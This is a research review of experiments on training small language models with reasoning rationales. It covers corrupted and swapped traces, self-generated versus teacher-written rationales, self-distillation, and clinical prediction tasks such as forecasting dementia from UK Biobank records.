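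*State over Tokens* (2025) proposes that reasoning tokens carry the state of a computation from one step to the next, and that people should not interpret them as English explanations. This could explain why traces that look wrong can still help. It explains the results with swapped traces less well, because training on randomly assigned traces does not teach the student to make its own trace depend on the maze. Any useful computation the student does while writing the trace probably happens in its internal activations rather than in the words.

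Mixtures of correct and swapped traces worked worse than either kind alone. With 50,000 training mazes, the from-scratch model solved 64.7% of mazes when a quarter of the traces were swapped and 60.0% when three quarters were, but its accuracy rose again when all were swapped. Valmeekam and colleagues conclude that consistency matters more than correctness. This may be because a student can learn to rely on traces that are always right or to ignore traces that are always irrelevant, but has trouble when it can't tell which kind it has just written. Self-generated rationales are also a mixture of good and bad, so they may most resemble these mixed traces, although an unsound rationale, unlike a swapped trace, concerns the right problem.

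Later training also raised accuracy while making valid traces less common. The researchers took the model that had learned from correct traces of cave-like mazes and trained it further with reinforcement learning that rewarded correct paths. Its accuracy rose from 56.2% to 89.1%, but the share of its correct paths that followed a valid trace fell from 81.1% to 43.4%.

### False numbers and shuffled steps in mathematics

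Li, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, damaged long mathematical rationales. The student, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, is well above the size limit for a small model. The teacher, QwQ-32B-Preview, wrote the rationales without seeing the answers, and the researchers kept 4,618 that reached the correct answer. When they altered the steps in a rationale, they left the written solution after it unchanged. The table gives average accuracy on four sets of competition problems.

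| Training data | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 56.7% |
| Correct rationales | 66.3% |
| Rationales that end in wrong answers | 63.1% |
| 70% of digits random | 62.0% |
| All digits random | 2.7% |
| Words such as "wait" removed | 63.0% |
| All steps in random order | 56.1% |
| All steps deleted | 49.5% |
| All steps replaced with steps from other problems | 44.5% |

False numbers in the rationales did little harm until every digit was random, but shuffling the steps removed the whole gain. The student trained on shuffled steps began more than 92% of its responses with words like "Alternatively" or "Wait", when it had nothing yet to reconsider. It had learned the style of careful reasoning without the order that makes it useful. Li and colleagues conclude that the structure of a rationale matters and that the content of individual steps matters very little.

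The second half of that conclusion is too strong. If 70% of digits are random, the true digit still appears about 37% of the time and each wrong digit only about 7% of the time. A student that learns these frequencies will still give the true digit the highest probability. The training stops favouring correct arithmetic only when all digits are random, which would explain the sudden fall from 62.0% to 2.7%. The student could also do arithmetic before it was trained on any of these rationales. Rationales that end in a wrong answer may likewise contain mostly sound steps.

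The smaller differences in the table are uncertain, since one of the four test sets has only 30 problems and another has only 40. Removing a fifth of words like "wait" gave a lower score than removing all of them, which is hard to explain except as noise. Shuffling or replacing steps did much more damage. This also supports the reply about coherence, because this student writes its rationale before its answer and depends on each step following from the last.

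### Wrong facts and right answers

Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025), in *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes*, used questions about a supplied text in their test. One asks where a man worked while he was employed at Haigazian University, from 1965 to 1966. The correct trace gives the relation between the two jobs, that one took place during the other, and quotes the relevant fact, that he worked at the History Museum of Armenia from 1964 to 1975. A program made the incorrect trace by choosing the wrong relation and the wrong fact. The correct answer followed both traces.

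| Questions | Student | Answers only | Correct traces | Incorrect traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overlapping events (CoTemp) | Llama-3.2-1B | 44.7% | 39.6% | 45.6% |
| | Qwen3-1.7B | 60.3% | 52.9% | 63.9% |
| | Llama-3.1-8B | 82.9% | 82.0% | 79.3% |
| Web searches (MARCO) | Llama-3.2-1B | 33.4% | 33.7% | 28.9% |
| | Qwen3-1.7B | 3.4% | 26.3% | 20.3% |
| Short stories (bAbI) | Llama-3.2-1B | 96.5% | 94.4% | 86.2% |
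| | Qwen3-1.7B | 97.9% | 94.4% | 95.2% |

Correct traces did better than incorrect ones in four of the seven comparisons. They clearly improved on answers alone in only one, where Qwen3-1.7B scored 3.4% after answer-only training, which suggests that something else had gone wrong with that training. Because the traces usually did not help, the experiment provides little evidence about why rationales help when they do.

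In Bhambri and colleagues' experiments, correct answers often came with faulty traces. After training on incorrect traces, Llama-3.2-1B cited a job at a Royal Air Force college in 1959 as the fact it needed, then correctly named the History Museum of Armenia. Training on correct traces did not prevent this. On the short stories, Llama-3.2-1B got the answer right with a faulty trace in 72% of cases and got both right in only 23%. The paper reports that correct traces led to correct answers for only 28% of test problems. That figure is low partly because the students seldom wrote a fully correct trace.

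They also ran a statistical test and concluded that whether a trace is correct is independent of whether the answer is correct. But they tested only students trained on incorrect traces, where one would expect little connection, and the test could have missed a link that exists.

A related experiment asked 100 people to rate four kinds of trace, 25 for each kind. Long traces from DeepSeek-R1 gave the best accuracy in three of the four student models but received the lowest ratings for how easy they were to follow, about 3.4 out of 5. The short rule-based traces scored about 4.8 and were among the least useful for training. *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* (2025) takes this pattern as evidence that the traces that help a model most need not be meaningful to people. The ratings show that readers' approval is a poor guide to what a student can learn from,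 but they don't establish the paper's claim, because a long and tiring text can still contain sound reasoning.

### Answering first and justifying afterwards

Sin, Bhardwaj and Poria (2026), in *Post-Reasoning*, separated the answer from the reasoning more completely. In their first experiment, which involved no training, they told models either to answer immediately or to answer immediately and then justify the answer. Asking for a justification raised accuracy in 99 of 117 combinations of model and benchmark. Llama-3.1-8B went from 7.1% to 11.6% on the AMC 8, a mathematics competition for American middle-school students. The average improvement was 15.57% relative to the original score, but many of the original scores were very low, so the absolute gains were smaller than that figure suggests.

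The model writes its justification after its answer, so only the instruction to justify can have made the difference. Sin and colleagues suggest that a model told to justify its answer prepares some of the reasons while choosing that answer. Asking for a summary after the answer instead of a justification lowered scores by 1.5 to 3.3 points on three benchmarks, and asking for a statement of confidence lowered them by 0.7 to 1.4 points. The request for reasons therefore seems to matter somewhat, but these gaps are small.

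The second experiment trained ten models, four of them below 10 billion parameters, on justifications for about 3,500 mathematics problems. Each model wrote its own justifications after being shown the correct answer. The researchers discarded justifications that were very short or revealed the answer too early, but they do not describe checking whether the arguments were sound. They left the answer out of the loss, so each model trained only on the justification. Even so, accuracy was higher than with immediate answers in 82 of 90 combinations, and higher than with the prompt alone in 66. Llama-3.1-8B reached 14.2% on the AMC 8, though Ministral-3-8B fell from 18.7% with the prompt to 17.9% after training.

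Including the answer in the loss lowered accuracy by 0.8 to 4.2 points in all nine tests across three models. So learning to explain given answers can improve how well a model chooses answers, much as the label-first students of Wadhwa and colleagues improved. The gains also extended beyond mathematics. Qwen3.5-9B's score on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, rose from 43.6% when it answered immediately to 60.9% after the training, but the prompt alone had already raised it to 58.7%.

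Sin and colleagues mainly compare against immediate answers rather than models that reason first. They acknowledge that hard problems may still need reasoning before the answer, and even their best trained model solved fewer than 12% of the problems from a harder competition, the Harvard-MIT Mathematics Tournament. They also did not train on scrambled or false justifications, so the improvement could come from the arguments, from the relevant words in them, or from practice in writing about mathematics.

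## Does a small model learn better from its own reasoning or from a stronger model's?

Sin and colleagues improved their models by training them on justifications the models had written. A stronger model would probably have written better ones, but small students often gain little from a stronger model's rationales, and some get worse. A student's own rationales suit it better, but they teach it little that it doesn't already know, and they can do harm if the student saw a solution while writing them. Combining the two sources has given the best results for very small students. All of these comparisons measure accuracy on questions without planted misleading cues, so they show which text a student can learn from, but not whether it stops taking shortcuts.

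### Long rationales and small students

In *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners*, Li, Yue and colleagues (2025) trained ten student models with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters on solutions to 7,500 mathematics problems. QwQ-32B-Preview wrote long solutions with many second thoughts, and Qwen2.5-32B wrote short ones. The researchers also collected solutions from Qwen2.5-72B and Qwen2.5-3B to compare teachers of different sizes. The teachers had to solve the problems themselves, and the researchers selected solutions by their answers. The table shows average accuracy on five mathematics tests for eight of the students.

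| Student | Long rationales | Short rationales | 72-billion teacher | 3-billion teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 14.8% | 19.5% | 16.9% | 20.4% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 15.8% | 19.5% | 16.5% | 18.5% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 27.0% | 34.2% | 32.2% | 33.0% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 40.3% | 43.4% | 39.7% | 39.4% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 32.5% | 33.1% | 32.8% | 31.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 48.9% | 47.2% | 48.9% | 42.3% |
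| Llama-3.1-8B | 35.2% | 31.5% | 25.6% | 25.1% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 73.0% | 59.3% | 59.5% | 53.0% |

Long rationales worked better than short ones only for students with at least 7 billion parameters. Teacher size mattered less, and only the three smallest students did better with the smaller teacher. Differences of under a point mean little, because one of the five tests has only 30 problems, and a single answer on it moves the average by 0.7 points.

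The mathematics version of Qwen2.5-1.5B had much less trouble with long rationales than the general version. Li, Yue and colleagues therefore suspect that small students struggle partly because they lack subject knowledge. They also found that training on long rationales or a large teacher's rationales mostly changed the probabilities of stylistic words such as "wait" and "but".

A student can pick up the style of a stronger model's long rationales without learning when to stop. *Making Small Language Models Efficient Reasoners* (2025) found that repetition caused over 60% of the wrong answers from a 1.5-billion-parameter student trained on long rationales from DeepSeek-R1. Some of the harm from this training may therefore come from text that never reaches an answer rather than from bad reasoning.

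### Tokens the student would almost never write

Supervised fine-tuning is most affected by the tokens to which the student model assigns the lowest probability. A token with a probability of 50% adds 0.69 nats to the loss, while one with a probability of 1% adds 4.6. *In Their Own Words* (Kim, Seo and Lee, 2025) measured how often such unlikely tokens occur when DeepSeek-R1 writes the rationales and Qwen3-0.6B is the student. The student assigned 6.7% of the tokens a probability below 1%. The average loss was roughly 0.86 nats per token, so these tokens accounted for at least a third of the loss. Many were logical connectors or words that mark a change of direction.

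The researchers' remedy is reverse speculative decoding. In ordinary speculative decoding, a small model proposes tokens and a large one checks them, which saves time. Here the large model proposes and the small one checks:

1. The teacher reads the problem and the text so far, and proposes the next token.
2. The student calculates the probability that it would give this token at the same point.
3. If the probability is at least 1%, the token stays. If not, the student draws a token from its own probabilities instead.
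4. Both models continue from the extended text until the rationale ends.

In the invented garage example, the text so far might be "The engine turns over briskly, so". The teacher proposes "compression", but the student gives that word a probability of 0.2%, so the student replaces it with "the". The teacher then continues with "battery is fine". The rationale still makes a sound point, but in words the student might have used.

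The 7-billion-parameter teacher in the main experiment solved 234 of the 1,000 training problems. Teacher and student together solved 180 of those 234, with up to 16 attempts per problem. For the other problems, the researchers trained the student on just the first 128 tokens of a failed attempt. The student replaced only 0.64% of the teacher's tokens, so the rationales were much less in the student's own words than the paper's title suggests.

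| Rationales used to train Qwen3-0.6B | Tokens below 1% | Average accuracy on four tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 25.95% |
| DeepSeek-R1's | 6.70% | 20.64% |
| The 7-billion-parameter teacher's | 2.98% | 20.34% |
| The student's own | 0.00% | 25.80% |
| Student proposes, teacher checks | 0.72% | 20.88% |
| Teacher proposes, student checks at 0.3% | 2.02% | 24.45% |
| Teacher proposes, student checks at 1% | 0.09% | 27.21% |
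| Teacher proposes, student checks at 10% | 0.06% | 26.41% |

Kim, Seo and Lee call the share of tokens with a probability below 1% the strongest predictor of failure, but it is only a rough predictor. The 7-billion-parameter teacher's rationales had less than half as many of these tokens as DeepSeek-R1's but did just as much harm. The student's own rationales had none and brought no improvement. Avoiding improbable tokens seems to prevent damage, but any gain has to come from the teacher.

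The size of the loss from DeepSeek-R1's rationales also needs careful interpretation. More than half of it came from GPQA, the graduate-level science test, where the student's score fell from 24.8% to 12.9%. Guessing among the four options would give 25%, so the trained student must often have failed to give a usable answer. The researchers cut responses off at 8,000 tokens on the mathematics tests and 16,000 on GPQA, which penalises a student that has learned to write at length without finishing. The gain from reverse speculative decoding is small, at 1.3 points.

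A later account of the method, *Reasoning Traces Tailored for Small Models*, reports a larger gain for the same student, from 24.55% to 29.72% on seven tests. It also reports that changing rationales while the teacher writes them works better than filtering finished ones or leaving parts of them out of the loss. One likely reason is that each replacement lets the teacher continue from wording the student can follow.

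### Why the rationales did not transfer

Kim, Seo and Lee then gave the rationales made with Qwen3-0.6B to six other students. Five got worse. The accuracy of Qwen3-1.7B, from the same family, fell from 39.3% to 34.8%, and that of Gemma-3-1B fell from 11.5% to 5.2%. Only Phi-4-Mini improved, by 2.8 points. When the researchers repeated the procedure with Qwen3-1.7B as the student that checks the tokens, its accuracy rose to 41.8%.

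Their explanation is that each model learns its own probabilities during its first training, so a step that is natural for one model can be very improbable for another. This fits the results for Qwen3-1.7B. But the rationales may also have been too weak for some students, since a 0.6-billion-parameter model helped write them. Qwen3-4B lost 1.1 points when it trained on these rationales and gained 1.8 when it trained on DeepSeek-R1's.

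Tailoring did not always help either. Llama-3.2-1B gained only 0.1 points from rationales made with its own probabilities. Those rationales averaged about 1,100 tokens, compared with 4,300 for Qwen3-0.6B, because the Llama model normally writes short responses. The researchers suggest that the short rationales gave it too little to learn from.

### The student's own text against someone else's

Two of these experiments compare a student's own rationales directly with a stronger model's. Training Qwen3-0.6B on its own rationales did not lower its accuracy, while training it on DeepSeek-R1's lowered it by 5 points. Kim, Seo and Lee also let the student make 203 attempts per problem instead of 16, to match the compute used by reverse speculative decoding. The student then solved 189 problems, more than the 180 that the two models had solved together, but training on these solutions still left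 its accuracy unchanged.

In Li, Yue and colleagues' experiment, Qwen2.5-3B was both a student and the small teacher, so it was trained on its own solutions and, separately, on those of a model 24 times larger. It scored 39.4% with its own solutions and 39.7% with the larger model's. With a mixture of one solution in five from the larger model and the rest its own, it scored 45.8%. The size of the mixture's advantage over the larger model's solutions is uncertain, because more than half of it came from six additional correct answers on two short tests. But the mixture did better than either source alone on all five tests.

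*Hint Tuning* (2026), whose experiments include students with 7 and 14 billion parameters, reports that training on self-generated rationales worked markedly better than training on DeepSeek-R1's. It argues that a student trained on a stronger model's rationales has to adapt to that model's notation and level of detail while also improving its problem solving. *Self-Distilled Reasoner* likewise reports that students did better in mathematics when trained on their own attempts than on a teacher's text. In both papers, the students could already solve many of the problems.

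The answer changes when the student lacks the relevant facts. Zhu and colleagues compared ordinary fine-tuning on a dataset's correct responses with Shenfeld and colleagues' self-distillation, which trains the student on text it has just generated. They tested both methods on tool use and multiple-choice science, where the students already had some of the relevant knowledge, and on questions about news from after the models' training.

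| Student | Partly known tasks: before | Dataset's text | Own text | News: before | Dataset's text | Own text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 46.6% | 68.9% | 63.7% | 1.5% | 36.8% | 10.3% |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 53.9% | 71.9% | 63.5% | 1.0% | 35.5% | 7.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48.0% | 70.5% | 41.4% | 0.3% | 48.3% | 5.8% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 58.5% | 71.2% | 69.0% | – | – | – |

(The figure of 63.7% is the average of the four task scores in the paper, which prints 66.4%.)

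A student model that has never seen a news story writes wrong answers to questions about it, and its attempts may never include the correct fact. This fits the earlier prediction that a better-informed writer helps most when the student lacks knowledge, although news questions test recall more than reasoning.

Training on its own text did help the student keep what it already knew. After training on tool use this way, three of the four students scored 2 to 3 points higher on general tests than after ordinary fine-tuning. Zhu and colleagues tested this approach as a competitor to their own method and changed the direction of its loss because of a known issue in the released code, so the comparison may understate how well it works. Their own method, which uses only the dataset's text, had the highest average on the partly known tasks for all four students, 0.6 to 1.8 points above ordinary fine-tuning.

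In *Teach Small Models to Reason by Curriculum Distillation*, Jiang, Lu and colleagues find that large models trained for extended reasoning can learn from their own reasoning, while ordinary language models "collapse" when they must rely on their own instead of imitating reasoning from another source. This may be why Qwen3 models, which already produce long reasoning, fare better in self-training than Llama-3.1-8B did.

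### When seeing the solution makes the model worse

Self-generated text can also do serious harm. In *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026) studied DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, Qwen3-8B and Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, and ran some tests on Qwen3-1.7B. The training problems came from DAPO-Math-17k, a varied collection of mathematics questions. The self-teacher saw a correct solution that the model had produced earlier, sometimes with its full working and otherwise with only the final write-up.

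The researchers first tested how including a solution in the prompt changes the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model's writing. On 100 problems that it could solve only some of the time, the unaided model averaged 13,054 tokens per response and used words such as "wait", "maybe" and "perhaps" 182.5 times. When the prompt included the full solution, it averaged 1,873 tokens and used these words 8.8 times, and its accuracy rose from 30% to 98%. When the prompt included only the final write-up, its responses were nearly as long and hesitant as the unaided ones, and accuracy reached 78%.

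Next, they fine-tuned the model on 800 of its own correct responses of each kind.

| Training of the 7-billion-parameter model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | AMC 2023 | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.8% | 37.9% | 89.1% | 92.2% |
| Responses written unaided | 51.0% | 40.0% | 87.7% | 90.9% |
| Responses written with the solution in view | 20.2% | 12.7% | 57.0% | 65.5% |

The same model wrote both sets of responses, one unaided and one with the solution in view. Every response reached the correct answer, so filtering by answer would have kept them all. Training on the unaided responses changed the model's scores little, while training on the others lowered them by 25 to 35 points on every test. Kim, Luo and colleagues explain that the short responses written with the solution in view depended on information the model doesn't have at test time. The model learns to write as confidently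 as someone who knows the answer, and loses the habit of checking its work.

On-policy self-distillation had a similar effect, even though the student trained on its own unaided attempts. The DeepSeek model's accuracy fell by about 40% on AIME 2024 and about 15% on AMC 2023 when the teacher saw the full working. The decline was smaller when the teacher saw only the write-up. Reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers raised accuracy slightly on both tests and made responses a little longer.

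Qwen3-8B showed the same pattern less strongly. In "thinking" mode, both methods shortened its responses, but self-distillation shortened them more and reduced accuracy to below its starting point. With that mode off, its score on AIME 2024 fell from 25% to 23%. The paper also reports that performance fell for Olmo-3-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-1.7B.

The teacher's and student's probabilities differed by an average of 0.076 nats per token, but by 0.516 on "Hmm" at the points where the gap was largest. A teacher that has seen the solution doesn't need to hesitate, so training makes the student hesitate less. *Self-Distilled Reasoner* capped how much such words could affect training, which may be one reason it reported gains in mathematics where Kim, Luo and colleagues found losses.

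In the two sets of 800 responses, the hesitant ones were also about six times longer and contained far more worked reasoning. To test the effect of uncertain words separately, the researchers penalised ten of them during reinforcement learning. Responses became shorter and accuracy fell, though less than with self-distillation. This is good evidence that suppressing uncertainty causes part of the damage. Asking the teacher to express more doubt raised its use of uncertain words from 8.8 to 31.4 per response, but this helped only a little, and the student still got much worse.

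A model that diagnoses faults could similarly stop ruling out alternatives. Without the answer, it might write "Maybe the battery is flat. But wait, the engine turns over briskly, so check the fuel." Given the answer, it might write "The gauge reads empty, so the tank is empty." Both rationales are correct, but only the first rules out a flat battery.

Self-distillation does not always lower accuracy. In chemistry, where the training and test questions shared six basic types, it had shortened responses and quickly improved scores. The mathematics training set had about 14,000 different problems, and the tests used others. To test whether this variety explained the difference, Kim, Luo and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, with thinking mode off, on between 1 and 512 mathematics problems. With 128 or fewer, self-distillation soon reached high scores on the training problems with responses up to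 eight times shorter. But on unseen mathematics, the models trained on the fewest problems declined the most, which the training scores alone would not have shown.

### Errors that the student repeats

Self-generated rationales avoid the mismatch because they use the student's own vocabulary and habits, but those habits include its mistakes. Suppose the garage's model has wrongly learned to treat a briskly turning engine as a sign of a worn starter motor. For a car with an empty tank, it writes that the starter is probably worn, adds that the fuel gauge reads empty, and correctly names the empty tank as the fault. The rationale passes the filter because the diagnosis is correct, and training on it makes the false claim about the starter more likely.

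A mechanic's rationale would state that if the engine cranks briskly, the starter is fine. The student would give that statement a low probability because it contradicts what the student has learned. Reverse speculative decoding could therefore remove the correction the student needs, unless the student's mistake also makes the final answer wrong.

Repeated rounds can make this worse. Kim, Seo and Lee ran three cycles of their method, each starting from the previous cycle's model. Qwen3-0.6B ended at 23.7%, below its score of 25.95% before training. They attribute the decline to increasingly narrow patterns of reasoning. Kim, Luo and colleagues saw a related effect when they let the self-teacher follow the student during training. As the student became more confident, so did the teacher, and accuracy fell further than with a fixed teacher. STaR should limit this kind of drift because it restarts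 from the original model each round.

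## Do rationales help a model predict disease from patient records?

Most of the tasks so far, such as puzzles and competition mathematics, have answers that can be reached by careful reasoning, but a patient's record may not contain enough evidence to determine whether the patient will fall ill. In a large controlled study, models with 7 to 8 billion parameters predicted dementia much worse after learning to write a rationale before the prediction than after training on labels alone. Putting the rationale after the prediction eliminated this drop in performance. Other medical studies report gains from rationales, but in most of them the evidence comes closer to determining the answer, and some did not include label-only training for comparison.

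### Predicting dementia up to five years ahead

Su, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Supervised Fine-tuning with Synthetic Rationale Data Hurts Real-World Disease Prediction*, trained Qwen3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B to predict whether a person would develop Alzheimer's disease or a related dementia within five years. The data came from UK Biobank, a long-running study of British volunteers, and covered 8,802 people who later developed dementia (the cases) and 33,764 with no recorded dementia (the controls). Each record lists the person's sex, earlier diagnoses, lifestyle measures and cognitive test results, with their age at each entry. The average record had fewer than 18 of the 1,167 possible entries.

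The researchers deleted the last year of records before each dementia diagnosis so that the models could not just detect a diagnosis already under way. They also matched controls to cases by sex and cut off their records at similar ages. Otherwise, a model could have used the age at which a record ended as a shortcut.

GPT-5.4, a much stronger model, wrote the rationales. It saw each record with the correct label and had to explain the label using only evidence in the record. It wrote each free rationale as a paragraph of six to eight sentences. In stepwise rationales, it listed the relevant events, weighed them and drew a conclusion. Both kinds came before the label in the main experiment. Because a stronger model wrote the rationales with the answer in view, the study is only indirect evidence about rationales that a small model writes for itself.

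The researchers combined the three training formats (labels alone, free rationales and stepwise rationales) with three sizes of training set, four learning rates, two models and seven ways of choosing tokens at test time, for a total of 504 configurations. These required only 72 trained models, because changing how a model chooses tokens requires no new training.

Only 189 of the 853 people in the test set were cases, so a model that always predicted "no dementia" would be right 78% of the time. The researchers therefore relied mainly on ROC-AUC, which measures how well a model ranks people by risk. If $S^+$ is the score of a randomly chosen case and $S^-$ that of a randomly chosen control, ROC-AUC is

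$$\Pr(S^+ > S^-) + \tfrac{1}{2}\Pr(S^+ = S^-)$$

Suppose a model scores two cases at 0.9 and 0.4, and three controls at 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The case has the higher score in five of the six case-control pairs, so the ROC-AUC is 0.83. Random scores give 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

| Training | Mean ROC-AUC | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3-8B | Best configuration | Gain from ten times more data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
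| Label-only | 0.734 | 0.719 | 0.750 | 0.849 | +0.065 |
| Free rationale first | 0.604 | 0.620 | 0.587 | 0.698 | +0.030 |
| Stepwise rationale first | 0.592 | 0.602 | 0.582 | 0.693 | +0.005 |

Even the best rationale-first configuration scored below the median label-only one, which reached 0.755. More data helped the label-only models most. Qwen3-8B, the more reasoning-focused model, did better than Qwen2.5-7B when both were trained on labels alone, but worse when both were trained with rationales.

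The scoring method may have added to the gap. The researchers took each score from the probabilities the model gave to "1" and "0" when it wrote its prediction. After writing a rationale for one answer, a model may give that answer nearly all the probability, so borderline and obvious cases get similar scores.

The yes-or-no predictions avoid this problem. The best label-only configuration identified 91 of the 189 cases and raised 26 false alarms, while the best free-rationale one identified 77 and raised 86. The ROC-AUCs would be about 0.72 and 0.64 if computed from these decisions alone, so roughly half of the gap between the two configurations remains.

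### True reasons that don't tell patients apart

A clinical expert who rated a sample of the rationales found little wrong with them, which counts against the obvious explanation that they were bad. The average ratings for coherence, medical correctness, relevance to dementia and fidelity to the record ranged from 7.0 to 8.7, apparently out of 10. But while a reader can judge whether one patient's rationale is medically true, they can't tell from it whether the same reasons would apply equally well to hundreds of people who stayed healthy.

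Suppose a study has 100 future dementia cases and 400 controls of the same age. Hypertension appears in the records of 60 cases and 220 controls, and delirium appears in the records of five cases and one control. Hypertension is a recognised risk factor for dementia, so a rationale that cites it is medically sound. But 21% of the people with hypertension are cases, only slightly more than the 20% in the whole study, while 83% of the people with delirium are cases. To rank people well, a model has to give delirium a lot of weight and hypertension almost none, and a list of true risk factors doesn't include those weights.

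Old age, for example, is one of the strongest risk factors for dementia, and GPT-5.4 was instructed to consider the effects of age. But age hardly helps to separate cases from controls in this dataset, because the researchers matched the two groups by age.

GPT-5.4 also knew the outcome. Its instructions were to explain how the record could plausibly lead to dementia if the patient was a case, and why the record lacked strong warning signs if the patient was a control. Hypertension can therefore be important evidence in one rationale and a minor detail in another, depending on a label that the student isn't given.

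Su and colleagues compared the errors of the best label-only and free-rationale configurations. The label-only model gave much higher scores to people with delirium, Parkinson's disease or cerebrovascular disease, which were all far more common among cases. The free-rationale model also responded to some of these conditions, but gave extra weight to disorders of the cornea, lung disease and duodenal ulcers, which are signs of poor general health.

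The label-only model was right about 119 people whom the free-rationale model got wrong, and the reverse was true for 45. Of the 119, 77 were controls whom the free-rationale model had flagged on weak evidence such as smoking, a high body mass index or low cognitive scores. The other 42 were cases it had dismissed, despite signs such as diabetes and depression, because their records contained no diagnosis of dementia. The researchers had cut off each case's record a year before the first such diagnosis, so cases lacked one just as controls did, and its absence couldn't help tell the two groups apart.

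The researchers also tested whether rationales could help without training. They prompted the two original models with five worked examples by GPT-5.4, each containing a record, a rationale and a probability of dementia. Mean ROC-AUC rose to 0.648, from 0.563 when they asked for reasoning but gave no examples. With the examples, Qwen3-8B mentioned delirium or other neurological signs in 80% of its rationales, up from 13%.

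Su and colleagues take this as evidence that the rationales contain useful guidance. That seems plausible, but they report no comparison with worked examples that had probabilities but no rationales, so some of the gain may have come from the records and probabilities themselves. The result was also well below the average for label-only training.

### The same rationales after the prediction

Rationale-first training probably did so badly partly because a rationale is much longer than a label, so only a tiny fraction of the training loss depends on who will develop dementia.

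The other reason is that the model has to base its prediction on its own rationale. The training rationales usually reveal the label, so the model gets little direct practice in predicting the outcome from the record, much as the path-finding models got little practice in choosing the right arm. If the model's rationale supports the wrong outcome at test time, the prediction will probably be wrong too.

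A test of label-first training helps separate these explanations. It used the same rationale texts but put them after the label. The table shows ROC-AUC.

| Training | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Label-only | 0.782 | 0.771 |
| Rationale-first | 0.738 | 0.676 |
| Label-first | 0.814 | 0.788 |

Label-first models have just as much text to learn, yet they did at least as well as label-only models, so the amount of text can't be the main problem. The harm comes from putting the rationale between the record and the prediction, as Su and colleagues also explain. Similarly, Wadhwa and colleagues found that their student models always did best on commonsense questions when they gave the label first.

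Label-first training beat label-only training by 0.032 and 0.017, which is weak evidence that the rationales taught the models something useful about dementia. The gains could be due to chance, and the study did not test whether scrambled rationales would have worked as well. Qwen2.5-7B's rationale-first score is higher here than the best one in the main experiment (0.698), so scores from the two experiments are not directly comparable.

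### Heart disease and the limits of the study

The researchers repeated the main comparison for cardiovascular disease, using Qwen3-8B, 1,533 training records and a single training run. Label-only training again scored higher, with a ROC-AUC of 0.669 against 0.632 for free rationales first. But the test set had only 171 cases, and the standard error of each score is roughly 0.025, so chance could account for the difference. In yes-or-no predictions, the rationale-first model identified more of the cases, about 21 compared with about five for the label-only model, which almost never predicted disease.

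The evidence for harm is therefore strong for dementia but only suggestive for heart disease. Both datasets come from the same British volunteers, and Su and colleagues did not test larger models or rationales written by clinicians. They tested label-first training only on dementia.

The researchers also did not test the models for shortcuts. The label-only model's strongest signals make medical sense, but some of its advantage could come from regularities in how UK Biobank collects data or how they chose the controls. Testing the same models on records from another country's health system would help show whether it does.

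### Diagnosing Alzheimer's from brain scans

Rationale-first training gave better results in an earlier study of the same disease. In *Large Language Models Are Clinical Reasoners*, Kwon, Ong and colleagues (2023) trained student models with 1.3 to 7 billion parameters to decide whether a person currently had Alzheimer's disease, mild cognitive impairment or normal cognition. In their method, Clinical Chain-of-Thought, GPT-4 wrote rationales after being given the correct diagnosis, and the students learned to write the rationale before the diagnosis.

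LLaMA2-7B was 71.5% accurate, compared with 68.4% for GPT-4 when it reasoned from two worked examples. The three diagnoses were about equally common, so guessing would give roughly 33%. The researchers report that student models trained with rationales did clearly better than those trained without them, but they show this only in a chart, without exact figures.

These students had much more direct evidence than the dementia models. Their input included the score from a standard test of memory and thinking, and a description of how far each of 14 brain regions had shrunk. The researchers labelled the shrinkage severe, mild or absent by comparing each region with the averages for people with each diagnosis. A phrase such as "severe hippocampal atrophy" therefore already points towards Alzheimer's disease, so a rationale that repeats it brings the student closer to the answer.

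Kwon and colleagues also tested the students on 428 records from an Australian study that had contributed no training data. Accuracy ranged from 66.1% to 70.0%, about the same as on the original data. This is a useful check for whether the students rely on cues that exist only in one dataset. But they don't report Australian results for students trained without rationales, so we can't tell whether the rationales made the students more robust.

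Wrong diagnoses often came with medically correct reasons. Two radiologists examined 32 rationales from cases that GPT-4 had misdiagnosed and found no medical error in 75% of them. The worked examples also had problems. In one, the patient had Alzheimer's disease but lacked a gene that raises the risk of it, and the rationale's conclusion was that the patient's decline was probably not due to Alzheimer's.

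### Hospital notes and laboratory tests

Niu, Ma and colleagues (2024) give a clearer comparison with and without rationales in *Knowledge-Augmented Multimodal Clinical Rationale Generation for Disease Diagnosis with Small Language Models*. They trained a model with only 87 million parameters to identify 25 types of disease from hospital notes and laboratory results. ChatGPT wrote the rationales after seeing the diagnoses.

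The researchers measured F1, which combines the share of predicted diagnoses that are correct with the share of real diagnoses that the model finds. Training with rationales raised F1 from 0.626 to 0.641 on one set of hospital records and from 0.683 to 0.699 on another. The gains are small but probably real, since each score is an average over five runs. Hospital notes often mention a condition or its treatment, so this task is closer to finding the relevant passage than to predicting future disease. The researchers tested only the accuracy of the model's diagnoses and the quality of its explanations, so they did not establish whether it relied on shortcuts.

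### Choosing better rationales for depression

Song, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested whether careful selection makes rationales more useful in *Does Rationale Quality Matter?*. Their student models learned to judge from a Reddit post whether its writer was likely to have major depression. A teacher model gave its own yes-or-no answer and then explained it, without seeing the correct label. For each depression post, the researchers collected ten explanations, had GPT-4o score them against the standard diagnostic criteria, and kept only the best. The table shows accuracy when GPT-4o was also the teacher and received the standard prompt.

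| Student | Before training | One rationale per post | Best of ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 59.2% | 86.2% | 89.0% |
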